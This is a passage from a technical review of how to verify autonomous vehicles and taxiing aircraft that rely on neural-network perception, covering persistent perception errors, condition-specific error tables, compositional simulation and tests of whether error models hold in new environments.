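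A simple remedy is to keep only one randomly chosen image from each run in each cell. This also changes the best cell width, because a wide cell then contains no more images than a narrow one, as long as every run contributes to both. An engineer therefore has little reason to accept the extra widening that a wide cell needs.

Even 500 runs count as independent samples only if the surroundings vary between them, because YOLO11 always gives the same output for the same image. If the light, background and obstacle were identical in every run, the car's exact position would almost completely determine whether the detector succeeds. The true detection rate at each exact position would then be close to 0 or 1, and the rates within any cell that had both hits and misses would span nearly 100 points, much more than a smooth curve would indicate. CARLA's camera adds some random grain by default,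 which reduces this effect, but the detection rate will change smoothly with distance only if everything else that affects the image varies substantially between runs.

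## Errors that persist from one image to the next

Successive images in a run are taken in the same surroundings, but the Markov chain samples each perception error independently, as if each image were taken on a different day.

### Where the assumption enters

When the chain combines an error table with the controller and the vehicle, it relies on this equation at every step *t*:

Pr( *ŝ*(*t*) given *s*(*t*) and all earlier states and estimates ) = α(*s*(*t*), *ŝ*(*t*)).

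The right-hand side comes from the confusion matrix and depends only on the present state, while the left-hand side could also depend on anything earlier in the run. Setting them equal assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the true state, earlier errors don't help predict the next one.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state independence only for their test images, but their chain also requires it for successive images within a run. Peper and colleagues draw the surroundings *e* anew at every step. To describe a foggy morning, they would have to draw *e* once per run or add a rule for how it changes.

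Several errors can still occur in a row under the assumption. When an aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway, TaxiNet places it on the centre-line in 38% of images, so it will often misplace an aircraft that stays there for several decisions. The chain reproduces these repeated errors because its state includes position. It omits only persistence from causes outside the state, such as glare.

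### Why errors last

Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so whatever causes the network to make an error in one is usually still there in the next. Glare from a low sun can last for a whole leg of a taxi route, and a worn stretch of centre-line stays in view until the aircraft has passed it.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes two cases from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings. In one, a laser-based detector misses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs laser light. In the other, the detector repeatedly reports a vehicle beside the road where there is only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles.

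Software that combines several images can prolong an error too. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) examines a driving system whose tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in nine images in a row. This rule keeps the system from losing an object when the detector misses it briefly, but at ten images per second it could also preserve a false detection for most of a second.

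Some causes of error do not last from one image to the next. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with detectors that miss an object in a single image but find it in the images just before and after. In an example from Salay and colleagues, a system repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If the cause is the car's reflective surface, it affects every image, but if the cause is rain, they treat the errors as independent, given that it is raining. The errors are not independent in a table that pools rainy and dry images, because one error is evidence of rain and so makes another error more likely.

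### One miss rate, many failure probabilities

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 20% of images, and a vehicle takes five images during its approach. If one detection is enough to stop the vehicle, it fails to stop only when the detector misses the obstacle in all five. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the detector instead detects the obstacle in either all five images or none, the probability is 20%, about 600 times higher.

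If a single miss is fatal for a second vehicle, independent misses cause it to fail with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, while misses that last the whole run still cause failure with probability 20%. Persistence therefore makes this vehicle much safer, although it makes the first one much more dangerous.

A Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", can model the cases between independent misses and misses that always persist. Let *q* be the chance that a miss follows a miss. To keep the overall miss rate at 20%, the chance that a miss follows a detection must be (1 − *q*)/4. Over five consecutive images, the probability of missing in all five is then 0.2*q*⁴, and the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − (1 − *q*)/4)⁴.

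| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a miss | All five missed | At least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 1.25 images | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 2 images | 1.3% | 53% |
| 80% | 5 images | 8.2% | 35% |
| 90% | 10 images | 13% | 28% |
| 100% | the whole run | 20% | 20% |

Every row has the same confusion matrix. A million unrelated images would determine the 20% almost exactly without showing which row applies.

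The rows don't cover every possibility. A detector that missed every fifth image would always miss one image in five and never miss all five. An engineer who knows only the miss rate can conclude only that the probability of missing all five images is between 0 and 20%, and the probability of missing at least one is between 20% and 100%.

In 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues injected perception errors into a simulated car, running each experiment at least 30 times. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. A two-state Markov chain made the vehicle ahead vanish from the car's list of objects, with separate settings for how often it vanished and for how long. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

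In another scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road. The detector found the pedestrian in every image, but the software sometimes lost the link to the previous detection and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of losing the link approached 50%, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it didn't predict the crossing and didn't brake. Here the danger came from frequent brief interruptions, because estimating speed takes several linked detections. Piazzoni and colleagues chose all these errors by hand, so the experiments show how persistence affects a car but don't measure how persistent real errors are.

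### Stuck and shifted readings on the taxiway

For the taxiing aircraft, which error persists also matters. If glare made TaxiNet output "centred, pointing left" regardless of the aircraft's true position and heading, an aircraft that started centred and straight would turn right at its first two decisions and then fail.

A lasting shift can be harmless. For example, a camera knocked slightly sideways could make TaxiNet read every heading one class too far left but every position correctly. The aircraft first turns right and moves slightly right of the line. TaxiNet then reads its heading as straight, so the controller turns it left until it points straight along the taxiway. From then on, TaxiNet reports "right of the line, pointing left", and the controller keeps the aircraft going straight. The aircraft stays one class off centre for the rest of the run without failing.

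The error tables can be used to bound the probability of harm even when a misreading persists from one image to the next. The earlier hand calculation assumed that errors are independent and multiplied 0.266 by 0.037 to get a 0.98% chance of turning right twice. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 3.7%, because two misreadings together can't be more likely than the rarer one alone. The chance of leaving the taxiway on the right within three decisions could be anywhere from 0 to 17%, compared with 0.90% when errors are independent. Both ranges assume that lasting conditions such as glare are as common in operation as in the test images.

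### How long real errors last

*Tracking the Trackers* (2017), an analysis of methods for following objects through video, reports that as many as 18% of the objects' paths contained no detections. Independent misses could hardly produce this, because even a detector that missed an object in half of all images would miss it ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. But some of those objects were probably small, distant or hidden, and a table split by distance and visibility would account for part of the effect. Detectors have also improved much since 2017.

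Motro and Ghosh call detections at nearby time steps "highly correlated" and tested this indirectly by building a tracker that allows for misses and false detections that persist, then removing each feature in turn. The tests used ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles. The scores below combine misses, false detections and confusions between vehicles, and higher is better.

| Detector | Full tracker | Without lasting misses | Without lasting false detections |
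|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN (laser) | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| VoxelJones (laser) | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| MonoGRNet (camera) with sparse laser data | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Allowing for lasting false detections raised the score by 5 to 14 points, while allowing for lasting misses raised it by about one point at most. Part of the first gain comes from the tracker's assumption that false objects rarely move. The second gain may be small because the tracker already accounts for vehicles hidden behind others, a major cause of lasting misses, so it doesn't show that misses are independent. The scores are evidence that errors persist, but they can't be used to set *q* in a safety calculation.

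### Giving the model a memory

One repair is to add a hidden condition *c*, such as "glare" or "no glare", with its own transition probabilities T(*c*, *c′*) and a separate error table α for each condition. The chain then moves from (*s*, *c*) to (*s′*, *c′*) with probability

T(*c*, *c′*) · Σ α*c*(*s*, *ŝ*) · [ vehicle(*s*, controller(*ŝ*)) = *s′* ], summing over all estimates *ŝ*.

Errors are still independent given the state *s* and the condition *c*, but they can now persist from one image to the next because the condition does. With two conditions, the model of the taxiing aircraft has 30 states instead of 15, which a model checker handles easily.

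Motro and Ghosh's tracker treats each object as either "detectable" or not, and this state can persist from one image to the next. In their example, an object is detectable 95% of the time, and the influence of its current state halves at each step. A detectable object then has a 2.5% chance of becoming undetectable at the next step, and an undetectable one has a 52.5% chance of staying so. The probability of three misses in a row after a detection is therefore 0.025 × 0.525², or 0.7%, compared with 0.0125% for independent misses at a rate of 5%. If the tracker had put the probability that a car exists at 99.9%, three misses would lower it to 87.5% under this model, but to 11% if misses were independent.

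To estimate T, an engineer needs recordings with many changes of condition and enough images in each condition to fill its table. The conditions also have to include whatever makes errors persist from one image to the next. Watson and colleagues use separate tables for bright and dark images, but a worn centre-line would still make successive errors correlated in either lighting condition.

If nobody knows the cause of persistent errors, the engineer can add recent errors to the state instead. For the taxiing aircraft, a table covering every pair of true state and previous reading would have 225 rows. Boeing's 11,108 images would average 49 per row, and the images would have to come in consecutive pairs. Recording only whether the previous reading was correct would reduce the table to 30 rows.

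In 2023, Piazzoni and colleagues fitted a memory of this kind to 1,000 real driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset. For each zone around the car and each of four visibility levels, they counted how often a detected object stayed detected and how often a missed one stayed missed. Zones are 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep. Some contain few objects or none, and a zone without data is given roughly the average of its neighbours. This is reasonable for generating test drives, but it does not provide a bound for a safety proof. The labels are also half a second apart, so a miss that begins and ends between two labels is not counted.

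A memory of one step also restricts the distribution of error lengths. If 80% of misses continue into the next image, one miss in five lasts a single image and about one in nine lasts more than ten. No value of *q* fits a detector that has many single-image misses and a few that last the whole run. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews richer models, including one that uses a recurrent neural network to generate errors with long-term correlations. The network's memory is a list of continuous numbers, so a tool that needs finitely many states can't use it directly.

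Counting error sequences in whole runs avoids having to choose how many earlier images the error model takes into account. For the tracker that loses an object after nine misses, an engineer would count how many approaches contain nine misses in a row. The choice of how many earlier images to include can greatly change the computed probability. With a 20% miss rate, the chance that the detector misses any given nine consecutive images is one in two million if misses are independent, but 3.4% if streaks of misses last five images on average. Salay and colleagues warn that direct counting is hard because the event is rare. Finding no such sequence in 500 independent approaches would show only that its probability per approach is below 0.7%, at 95% confidence. The count also applies only to vehicles that approach in the same way, since a slower one takes more images.

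Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, also learn from complete simulated runs. They count how often each state follows each other state and turn the counts into probability intervals. Their states include what the sensors report, so the probability of one report can depend on the report before it. They then refine the model where its risk estimates are too imprecise. While the system operates, the resulting monitor computes the highest possible risk of a violation within the next few steps, given the intervals. It doesn't give the probability of failure on a trip before the trip starts, and the engineer still has to choose the states.

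The most cautious fix lets a worst-case adversary choose the error rate at every step from within an interval. An interval MDP already works this way, but its interval must contain the miss rate after every possible history, and a confidence interval for the average miss rate doesn't guarantee that. For example, 200 misses in 1,000 independent images give a confidence interval of 17.6–22.6%, but the miss rate right after a miss could be 50% or more.

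If an engineer could show that the miss rate always stays between 12.5% and 50%, whatever happened in earlier images, the chance of five misses in a row would be at most 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The chance of at least one miss in five images would be at most 97%. The detector in the second row of the table above satisfies this condition, and its true chances are 1.3% and 53%. To show that the condition holds, the engineer would need data from the worst circumstances the vehicle will meet, not just a large pooled test set.

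*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead sets limits on the size of the error, with a separate limit for each region of the state space. Reachability analysis then covers every sequence of errors within those limits, including an error that stays the same from one image to the next. If the limits hold for 99% of images at each step, then by the union bound they hold for all five images of an approach with at least 95% probability, no matter how the errors depend on one another.

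Caution makes the results less precise. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measured this effect for several features of a single reading, rather than for successive images. Its estimator keeps a set of possible states instead of choosing one. The estimator was given the exact error rate of each feature and treated the errors as independent, although a hidden event made the features go wrong together. The set still contained the true state often enough, but grew to as much as 4.6 times the size it would have had with the true joint probabilities.

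### Fewer independent images than the data set contains

Persistence also affects the confidence intervals behind an error table. For a two-state chain, let λ be the chance that a miss follows a miss, minus the chance that a miss follows a detection. In a long recording, *n* successive images then determine the miss rate about as well as

*n* · (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

independent ones. With a 20% miss rate and misses that last five images on average, λ is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so seven images are worth one. An engineer who finds 140 misses in 700 such images and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula gets an interval of 17–23%. The interval should be about 13–29%, as for 20 misses in 100 independent images.

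When the data consist of many short runs, a different formula is more convenient. With *m* images per run and a correlation of ρ between any two images from the same run, the effective number of images is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). If ρ were 0.5 in the 500 CARLA runs by Cleaveland and colleagues, the 4,300 images in a five-metre cell would be equivalent to about 900 independent ones, and the interval should be about ±5.5 points instead of ±2.5.

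Correcting the intervals doesn't make the errors independent during operation, so the chain must still account for whether the previous image was a miss. Even a large set of images can provide little data on this dependence, because each run of misses ends only once. The 140 misses in the example form about 28 separate runs, which give a 95% interval of roughly 72–86% for the chance that a miss continues. Even if the 20% miss rate were exactly right, the probability of missing all five images could be anywhere from 5% to 11%.

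## Switching between known environment conditions

Engineers can observe and name some causes of lasting errors, such as light. When Watson and colleagues sorted Boeing's test images into bright and dark ones, TaxiNet classified the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The overall accuracy of 70% is a weighted average of the two, which implies that about 43% of the images are bright.

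TaxiNet also makes different errors in the dark. When the aircraft is centred and points right, and TaxiNet correctly places it on the line, TaxiNet recognises the heading in 258 of 262 bright images but only 84 of 295 dark ones. It usually classifies the heading in the dark images as "straight". When the aircraft is centred and straight, TaxiNet classifies the heading in the dark as "left" more often than "straight". Both errors send the aircraft to the right, because the controller fails to correct a rightward heading in the first case and makes a needless right turn in the second.

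Watson and colleagues therefore make a separate error table for each condition and build a Markov chain from each table, using the same controller and motion rule throughout. The engineer either states the order of the conditions or leaves it open. Unlike the hidden-condition model in the previous section, this method doesn't need the probability that the light changes from one step to the next.

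### A stretch of operation as a matrix and a vector

The 20-step blocks that saved computing time for the taxiing aircraft also make it possible to handle changes of light. Each block, or stretch, has one condition throughout, and two sets of numbers summarise it:

- the matrix **A**, whose entry A(*s*, *s′*) is the probability that an aircraft starting in state *s* gets through the stretch without failing and ends in *s′*
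- the vector **b**, whose entry b(*s*) is the probability that an aircraft starting in *s* fails at some point in the stretch

The entries in each row of A, plus the matching entry in b, add up to 1. If the starting state is uncertain and *x* lists the probability of each possible state, the failure probability is *x*·b, and *x*A lists the probabilities that the aircraft survives and ends up in each state.

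Suppose a stretch with summary (A₁, b₁) comes before one with summary (A₂, b₂). An aircraft fails if it fails in the first stretch, or if it survives that one, ends in some state, and fails from there in the second. The whole run therefore has the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

This has the same form as the summary of a single stretch, so an engineer can keep adding stretches. The calculation is exact for the given tables because, in a Markov chain, what happens after a stretch depends only on the state in which it ended.

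Watson and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that has only two safe states. The first two rows below show their example, and the last two apply the formula to two consecutive stretches of this kind.

| Stretches | Start | End in state 1 | End in state 2 | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | state 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| one | state 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| two | state 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
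| two | state 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The 0.34, for instance, is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1. Treating each stretch as a 20% risk would give 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is too high because a system that survives the first stretch may have moved to the safer state.

### Bright and dark taxi runs

Watson and colleagues computed the failure probability over two stretches, or 40 steps, for each order of lighting conditions. In their near-ideal start, the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and a small optimisation assigns the other 10% to the worst state. The looser start requires only a 90% chance that the aircraft is at most one position class off centre, with any heading.

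| Light | Near-ideal start | Looser start |
|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

Even the 3.0% failure rate is mostly due to the tenth of starts that are badly placed. In all-bright runs, an aircraft that actually starts centred and straight fails 0.9% of the time, while one that starts at the far right, pointing right, fails 22.1% of the time. Weighting these rates by the share of each start gives 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030.

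The badly placed tenth also explains why starting in the dark is worse. An aircraft that starts at the far right, pointing right, fails in 83% of dark stretches. If the bright stretch comes first, most badly placed aircraft recover before the dark one begins. An aircraft with a perfect start has about a 31% risk of failure in either order.

An engineer can also set a permitted risk and use b to find the starting states that meet it. For two bright stretches, four of the 15 states keep the risk to about 1%, and seven keep it below 5%. For a single dark stretch, no state keeps the risk below 26.5%. The best state is at the far left, pointing straight, rather than on the centre-line, presumably because TaxiNet's errors in the dark push the aircraft to the right.

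### Why the pooled figure describes no real run

The last row of the table comes from a model with a single error table for all the images, as in the earlier studies of TaxiNet. This model draws the lighting afresh at every step, with a 57% chance of dark, so a dark spell lasts 2.3 steps on average. After a mistake caused by darkness, the aircraft has a good chance of getting a bright image at the next step and correcting its course, whereas an aircraft taxiing at night keeps getting dark images.

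The pooled figure of 30.7% is a reasonable estimate of the average risk over many trips. If 43% of trips were bright throughout and 57% dark throughout, the average from the near-ideal start would be 33%. But almost no trip has a risk near the average. The pooled figure is ten times the true risk for a bright trip and little more than half the true risk for a dark one, and readers can't tell from it that restricting the aircraft to daylight would remove most of the risk.

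The pooled model's average is also wrong on longer trips. If the risks continue at the same rates, about 80% of trips fail within 200 steps in the pooled model. If the light stays constant during each trip, roughly 57% would fail, because nearly all the dark trips fail and very few of the bright ones do.

The split makes the error estimates less certain, but Watson and colleagues don't calculate by how much. Their tables contain point estimates, and the low figure for bright light depends on errors that TaxiNet rarely makes. Among the 262 bright images mentioned above, TaxiNet classifies the heading as "left" once. The 95% interval for that error rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.1%, so the true rate could be more than five times the estimate. The 3.0% figure is therefore much less certain than the difference between bright and dark.

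### A race track as a sequence of conditions

Watson and colleagues also apply the method to their model racing car. The condition is the shape of the track, which can be straight, a left turn or a right turn. The car moves on a grid and has eight possible headings. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's state from 21 laser distances. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or needs more than 30 steps for a segment. The table shows the results for a car that starts centred and facing forward with at least 90% probability.

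| Track | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| four straights | 0.0% |
| right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% |
| four right turns | 6.9% |
| four left turns | 33.8% |
| right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% |

Watson and colleagues conclude that the car may be fit for a clockwise loop but needs more work before it drives a counter-clockwise one. The last row is the most surprising, because a track with one left turn is riskier than a track with four. At most 6% of the cars fail before that turn, so at least 48% of the remaining cars fail in it. But a car that begins with a left turn fails there at most 33.8% of the time.

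The difference must come from the car's position and heading when it enters the turn. The right turn and the straights probably leave it in a position that makes the left turn harder. Measuring one failure rate for each type of segment and multiplying them would miss this effect, whereas the matrix A carries the position over from one segment to the next.

Preparing the summaries took 361 seconds for the three types of segment, compared with 80 seconds for the two light conditions. After that, computing all 30 worst-case figures for both systems took less than 0.2 seconds. PRISM can also derive a formula that covers every starting state at once, but it took 6.9 seconds to do so for a single bright stretch and ran out of memory on two, with its default limit of one gigabyte. An engineer can instead check each starting state separately, but must repeat the checks for every new sequence.

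### A bound for any order of conditions

Nobody can list in advance every sequence of light that an aircraft will meet. Watson and colleagues therefore give a rule that bounds the failure probability for every order at once. It requires a precondition, meaning a restriction on the probabilities of the starting states, with two properties:

1. From any start that meets the precondition, the chance of failing in the next stretch is at most ε, whichever condition that stretch has.
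2. After the stretch, the surviving aircraft meet the precondition again.

Each stretch then starts in an acceptable state, so an aircraft completes it without failure with probability at least 1 − ε. Over *k* stretches in any order, the probability of failure is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

In the two-state example, suppose the precondition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start has probability 0.7 for state 1 and 0.3 for state 2, and it fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper gives 0.15, which is too low.) The runs that don't fail are then in state 1 with probability 0.58. From the opposite extreme, with probability 0.7 for state 2, the runs that don't fail are in state 2 with probability 0.63. Both results meet the precondition, as do the results from every start in between.

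The bound for two stretches is therefore 1 − 0.83² = 31.1%, while the exact figure from the worst start is 30.1%. For ten stretches, the bound is 84% and the exact figure is 80%. The bound is too high because it uses the worst permitted start for every stretch, but the survivors of one stretch are never distributed that badly when the next begins.

Without a precondition, ε would have to be the largest entry in any of the b vectors. For the taxiing aircraft that is 83% per stretch, which is too high to be useful. Watson and colleagues instead pick a value of ε and define the precondition to include every starting state whose risk in the next stretch is at most ε in each condition. The Z3 solver then checks whether the runs that survive the stretch still meet the precondition. If they don't, the engineer tries a higher ε.

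For dark stretches, the check fails at values of ε from 27% to 30%. A few starting states have a risk that low, but aircraft that have just survived a dark stretch are in worse positions on average, so the next one is riskier for them. Below 26.5%, the check succeeds only because no starting state meets the precondition, so the rule doesn't apply to any of them.

For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the procedure works at ε = 30.6%. The guarantee is that at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)^*k* of runs fail:

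| Stretches | Bound for any order of bright and dark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% |
| 2 | 51.8% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 97% |

(The near-ideal start doesn't meet this precondition, because its badly placed tenth raises the risk of a dark stretch to 35%. That is why the 55.1% for two dark stretches can be higher than the 51.8% here.)

A bound that holds for every order of conditions has to cover a run that is dark throughout, so it can't be much lower than the all-dark figure. For a run with nine bright stretches and one dark one, the bound is still 97%, although the actual risk from a perfect start is about a third. An engineer who knows that darkness is rare can't use that knowledge in the rule. If every stretch is bright, ε can be 1%, and the bound for ten stretches is 9.6%.

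On the race track, the rule gives ε = 0 for straights, for any number of segments. For tracks made of straights and right turns, the lowest ε that works is 13%, and the bound for four segments is 43%, about six times the 6.9% computed directly for four right turns. Including left turns raises ε to 74%, which is too high to be useful.

The rule also assumes that the light changes only between stretches. With 20-step stretches, it doesn't cover an aircraft that passes through a hangar's shadow for five steps. Shorter stretches would cover this case, but the engineer would have to find a new ε for them, and *k* would be larger.

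Watson and colleagues are cautious about all these percentages, stressing that both case studies use high-level abstractions of actual systems. They expect more accurate models to give lower failure probabilities, but they have not shown this.

### Composing simulations instead of error tables

Joining stretches also works without an error table. In statistical model checking, engineers run the whole system many times in a simulator and count how often it fails. They don't need a formula for the network, the controller or the vehicle, and they don't have to divide the state into cells. The simulator still has to produce realistic sensor data, and long simulations take a lot of computation.

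Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, reduced that computation by splitting the simulations. In one of their tests, a car follows another to a crossing, where the leading car turns left, turns right or goes straight. The following car must stay between 5 and 15 metres behind. They simulated the approach once and used the positions where it ended as the starting positions for all three continuations. This took about a quarter of the simulator steps needed for complete runs and gave similar probabilities.

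They added runs until the uncertainty in the cars' average final positions stabilized. This doesn't directly limit the error in the failure probability, so that probability is best read as an estimate. The method also covers only requirements that can be checked separately at each moment, such as keeping a distance.

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, allow requirements that depend on the past, such as "no more than one near-stop". They simulate each type of road separately, from its own range of starting states, and reuse those runs for any route. A run through an intersection may have started at a speed that is rare for cars coming off a straight road, so they give it a weight:

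weight = (how often the previous road ends in this state) / (how often the simulations of this road start in it).

If cars leave the straight road at high speed twice as often as the intersection runs begin at high speed, each fast run counts double. The weights serve the same purpose for continuous states as the matrix A does for error tables. The method fails where cars leave the road in states from which no intersection run began, because there are no runs to weight. The two frequencies also become hard to estimate when the state consists of many numbers. The method again relies on the Markov assumption, so the state has to include anything that persists from the road into the intersection, such as glare.

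Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator on seven routes, with four requirements for each. In 26 of the 28 cases, the composed estimate was within 8 percentage points of the estimate from 1,000 complete runs, and the largest gap was 11.6 points. For the two safety requirements on the five routes with a fixed order, the composed estimate was the more optimistic one in nine of the ten cases. Several of these gaps were 5 to 8 points, which is too large to be due to chance. Optimistic estimates are tolerable when a developer wants quick feedback, but estimates used in a safety argument must err on the side of caution.

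In 15 minutes, the method produced 14.6 times as many runs as simulating complete routes did, partly because it could simulate the different road types in parallel. With equal computing time, the two approaches were about equally accurate. The method therefore saves computing time by reusing runs, and it saves more as the number of routes grows.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) present *ScenicProver*, a tool that returns a guaranteed lower bound on safety instead of an estimate. It joins the parts of a system rather than successive stretches of a trip, and treats known and unknown conditions differently. In their example, a car brakes for the vehicle ahead using the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. They assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow.

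When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate regardless of the camera's reading. Vin and colleagues prove this with a proof checker. The proof covers 35% of the situations in their model, and they run all their simulations on the other 65%. They use a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound to turn the simulation results into a lower limit, and a union bound to combine it with the limits for the other parts.

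After eight hours of simulation, the lower limit on the probability that the car kept its distance was 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the same testing time gave a lower limit of 91.55%. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proofs covered 53% of situations and raised the lower limit from 99.61% to 99.81%.

Unlike the taxiing figures of Watson and colleagues, these limits account for the finite number of simulations. But they apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. That gap could be large here, because the simulation generates no camera images. It uses the true distance plus a little Gaussian noise as the camera's reading, which is itself a perception error model and was not fitted to a real camera.

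The bound also depends on how often the simulated world contains rain or a narrow vehicle ahead, because a statistical method needs these frequencies to draw its samples. Watson and colleagues point out that statistical model checking isn't suited to models that leave choices open, so it can't provide a bound that holds for every order of conditions, as theirs does.

### Listing the conditions and recognising them

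In all of these methods, a person has to decide which conditions exist. Watson and colleagues leave this to a domain expert, who also has to supply labelled data for each condition. Pomalapally and colleagues need a list of road types, and Vin and colleagues need a program that describes the possible scenes. If the expert lists only "bright" and "dark", images of a wet taxiway at night go into the dark table in whatever proportion they occur in the data, so the dark table has the same fault as the pooled one, on a smaller scale.

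Some conditions change gradually, with no natural boundary between them. At dusk, for example, a cut-off between bright and dark puts nearly identical images into different tables. Watson and colleagues plan to study continuous changes, but their present method has no tables for intermediate conditions.

Someone or something also has to recognise the current condition. The taxiing controller ignores the light, so recognition matters only for deciding whether the 3% or the 55% applies to a given trip. For the racing car it matters at every step, because the controller steers differently on each type of segment. Watson and colleagues assume that the controller always identifies the segment type correctly. If it misidentified a left turn as a right turn, the car could steer into the wall, and none of the percentages for the race track include that possibility. In ScenicProver, the simulated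 scene contains a setting for the weather, so the tool can look up whether the laser's guarantee applies. A real car would have to infer the weather from its sensors, which can be wrong about rain as well as distance.

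## Testing whether the error model holds in a new environment

Separate error tables help only with conditions that someone has listed and photographed. If an engineer computes a failure probability from labelled images of one airport, that result by itself gives no information about another airport with different paint, tarmac and weather. With only the bright images from Watson and colleagues, an engineer would compute a 3.0% risk over 40 steps, whereas the dark images give 55.1%.

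Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two kinds of change. A new controller or route changes how often the aircraft is in each state, but the error table stays valid as long as the error rates are uniform within each cell. New surroundings can change the table's rows. Scarbro and Mangal call this deployment shift.

They argue that probability intervals give some protection against deployment shift, since the true rates may move within the intervals. But the width of a confidence interval reflects only how few images the engineer had, so it shrinks as the engineer collects more images at the first airport, regardless of how different the next airport is.

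### Checking new data against the old intervals

Peper and colleagues therefore test the old intervals on data from the new environment. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect labelled readings in the original environment, compute an interval for each reading in each cell, and combine the intervals with the controller and the vehicle into an interval MDP.
2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of safety that the intervals allow.
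3. Collect readings in the new environment, recording the true state each time.
4. For each cell, turn the new counts into a belief about the error rates there.
5. Compute how much of that belief lies inside the old intervals, and combine the cells' scores into one score for the system.

The method's main attraction is that step 5 tests whether any difference between the two environments stays inside the intervals. If it does, the safety bound still holds, because the model checker has already allowed for it. An ordinary significance test would check only whether the environments differ at all, and with enough images it would almost always find that they do.

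The belief in step 4 is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of rates that add up to 1. It has one positive number *a* for each of the *K* possible readings, and its density at the rates *p*₁, …, *p*K is proportional to

*p*₁^(*a*₁ − 1) · … · *p*K^(*a*K − 1).

Peper and colleagues start with every *a* equal to 1, which makes all lists of rates equally likely. This starting belief is called the prior. They update it by adding each reading's count to its *a*.

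### One cell worked through

In the running example, a car has to climb out of a valley, and a network estimates its position from an image. The 11 possible readings are classes of position error. In one cell, 28 new readings give counts of 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 in five classes and 0 in each of the other six. Adding 1 to each count gives 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8 in the five classes and 1 in each of the other six, for a total of 39.

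The example gives no old intervals for this cell. Suppose that 100 training images, the number used per cell in the experiment, had almost the same proportions. With α = 0.05 divided among the 11 readings, the comparison is:

| Error class | Old count | Old interval | New count | Average of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second | 11 | 4–23% | 3 | 10% |
| third | 25 | 14–39% | 7 | 21% |
| fourth | 39 | 26–54% | 11 | 31% |
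| fifth | 25 | 14–39% | 7 | 21% |
| each of the other seven | 0 | 0–6% | 0 | 3% |

The method draws many random lists of rates from the belief, and the score is the share of lists in which all 11 rates lie inside their intervals. Here the score is about 25%, even though nothing has changed between the two environments. With twice as many new images in the same proportions, it would be about 75%, and with four times as many, about 99%. If the 28 readings had all shifted by one class, the score would be well below 1%. A high score is therefore evidence that the error model still holds, but a low score can mean either that the environment has changed or that the engineer has too few images.

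Much of the loss comes from the prior. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, write the updated estimate of a rate as a weighted average,

*n*₀/(*n*₀ + *n*) · (prior estimate) + *n*/(*n*₀ + *n*) · (observed share),

where *n* is the number of observations and *n*₀ is the number that the prior is worth. In this cell *n*₀ is 11 and *n* is 28, so the prior has a weight of 28%. It puts 18% of the probability on seven readings that never occurred.

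Gerasimou and Zhao warn that uninformative priors can distort verification results. They derive better ones from what experts know about the whole system, such as the success rate of a robot's last 200 fruit-picking missions. Nobody has such records for a new airport. Using the old error table as the prior would require fewer new images, but it would assume that the old error rates still hold, which is what the test is meant to check. If the prior counted as much as a few hundred images, a cell in the table could pass before anyone had taken a picture at the new airport.

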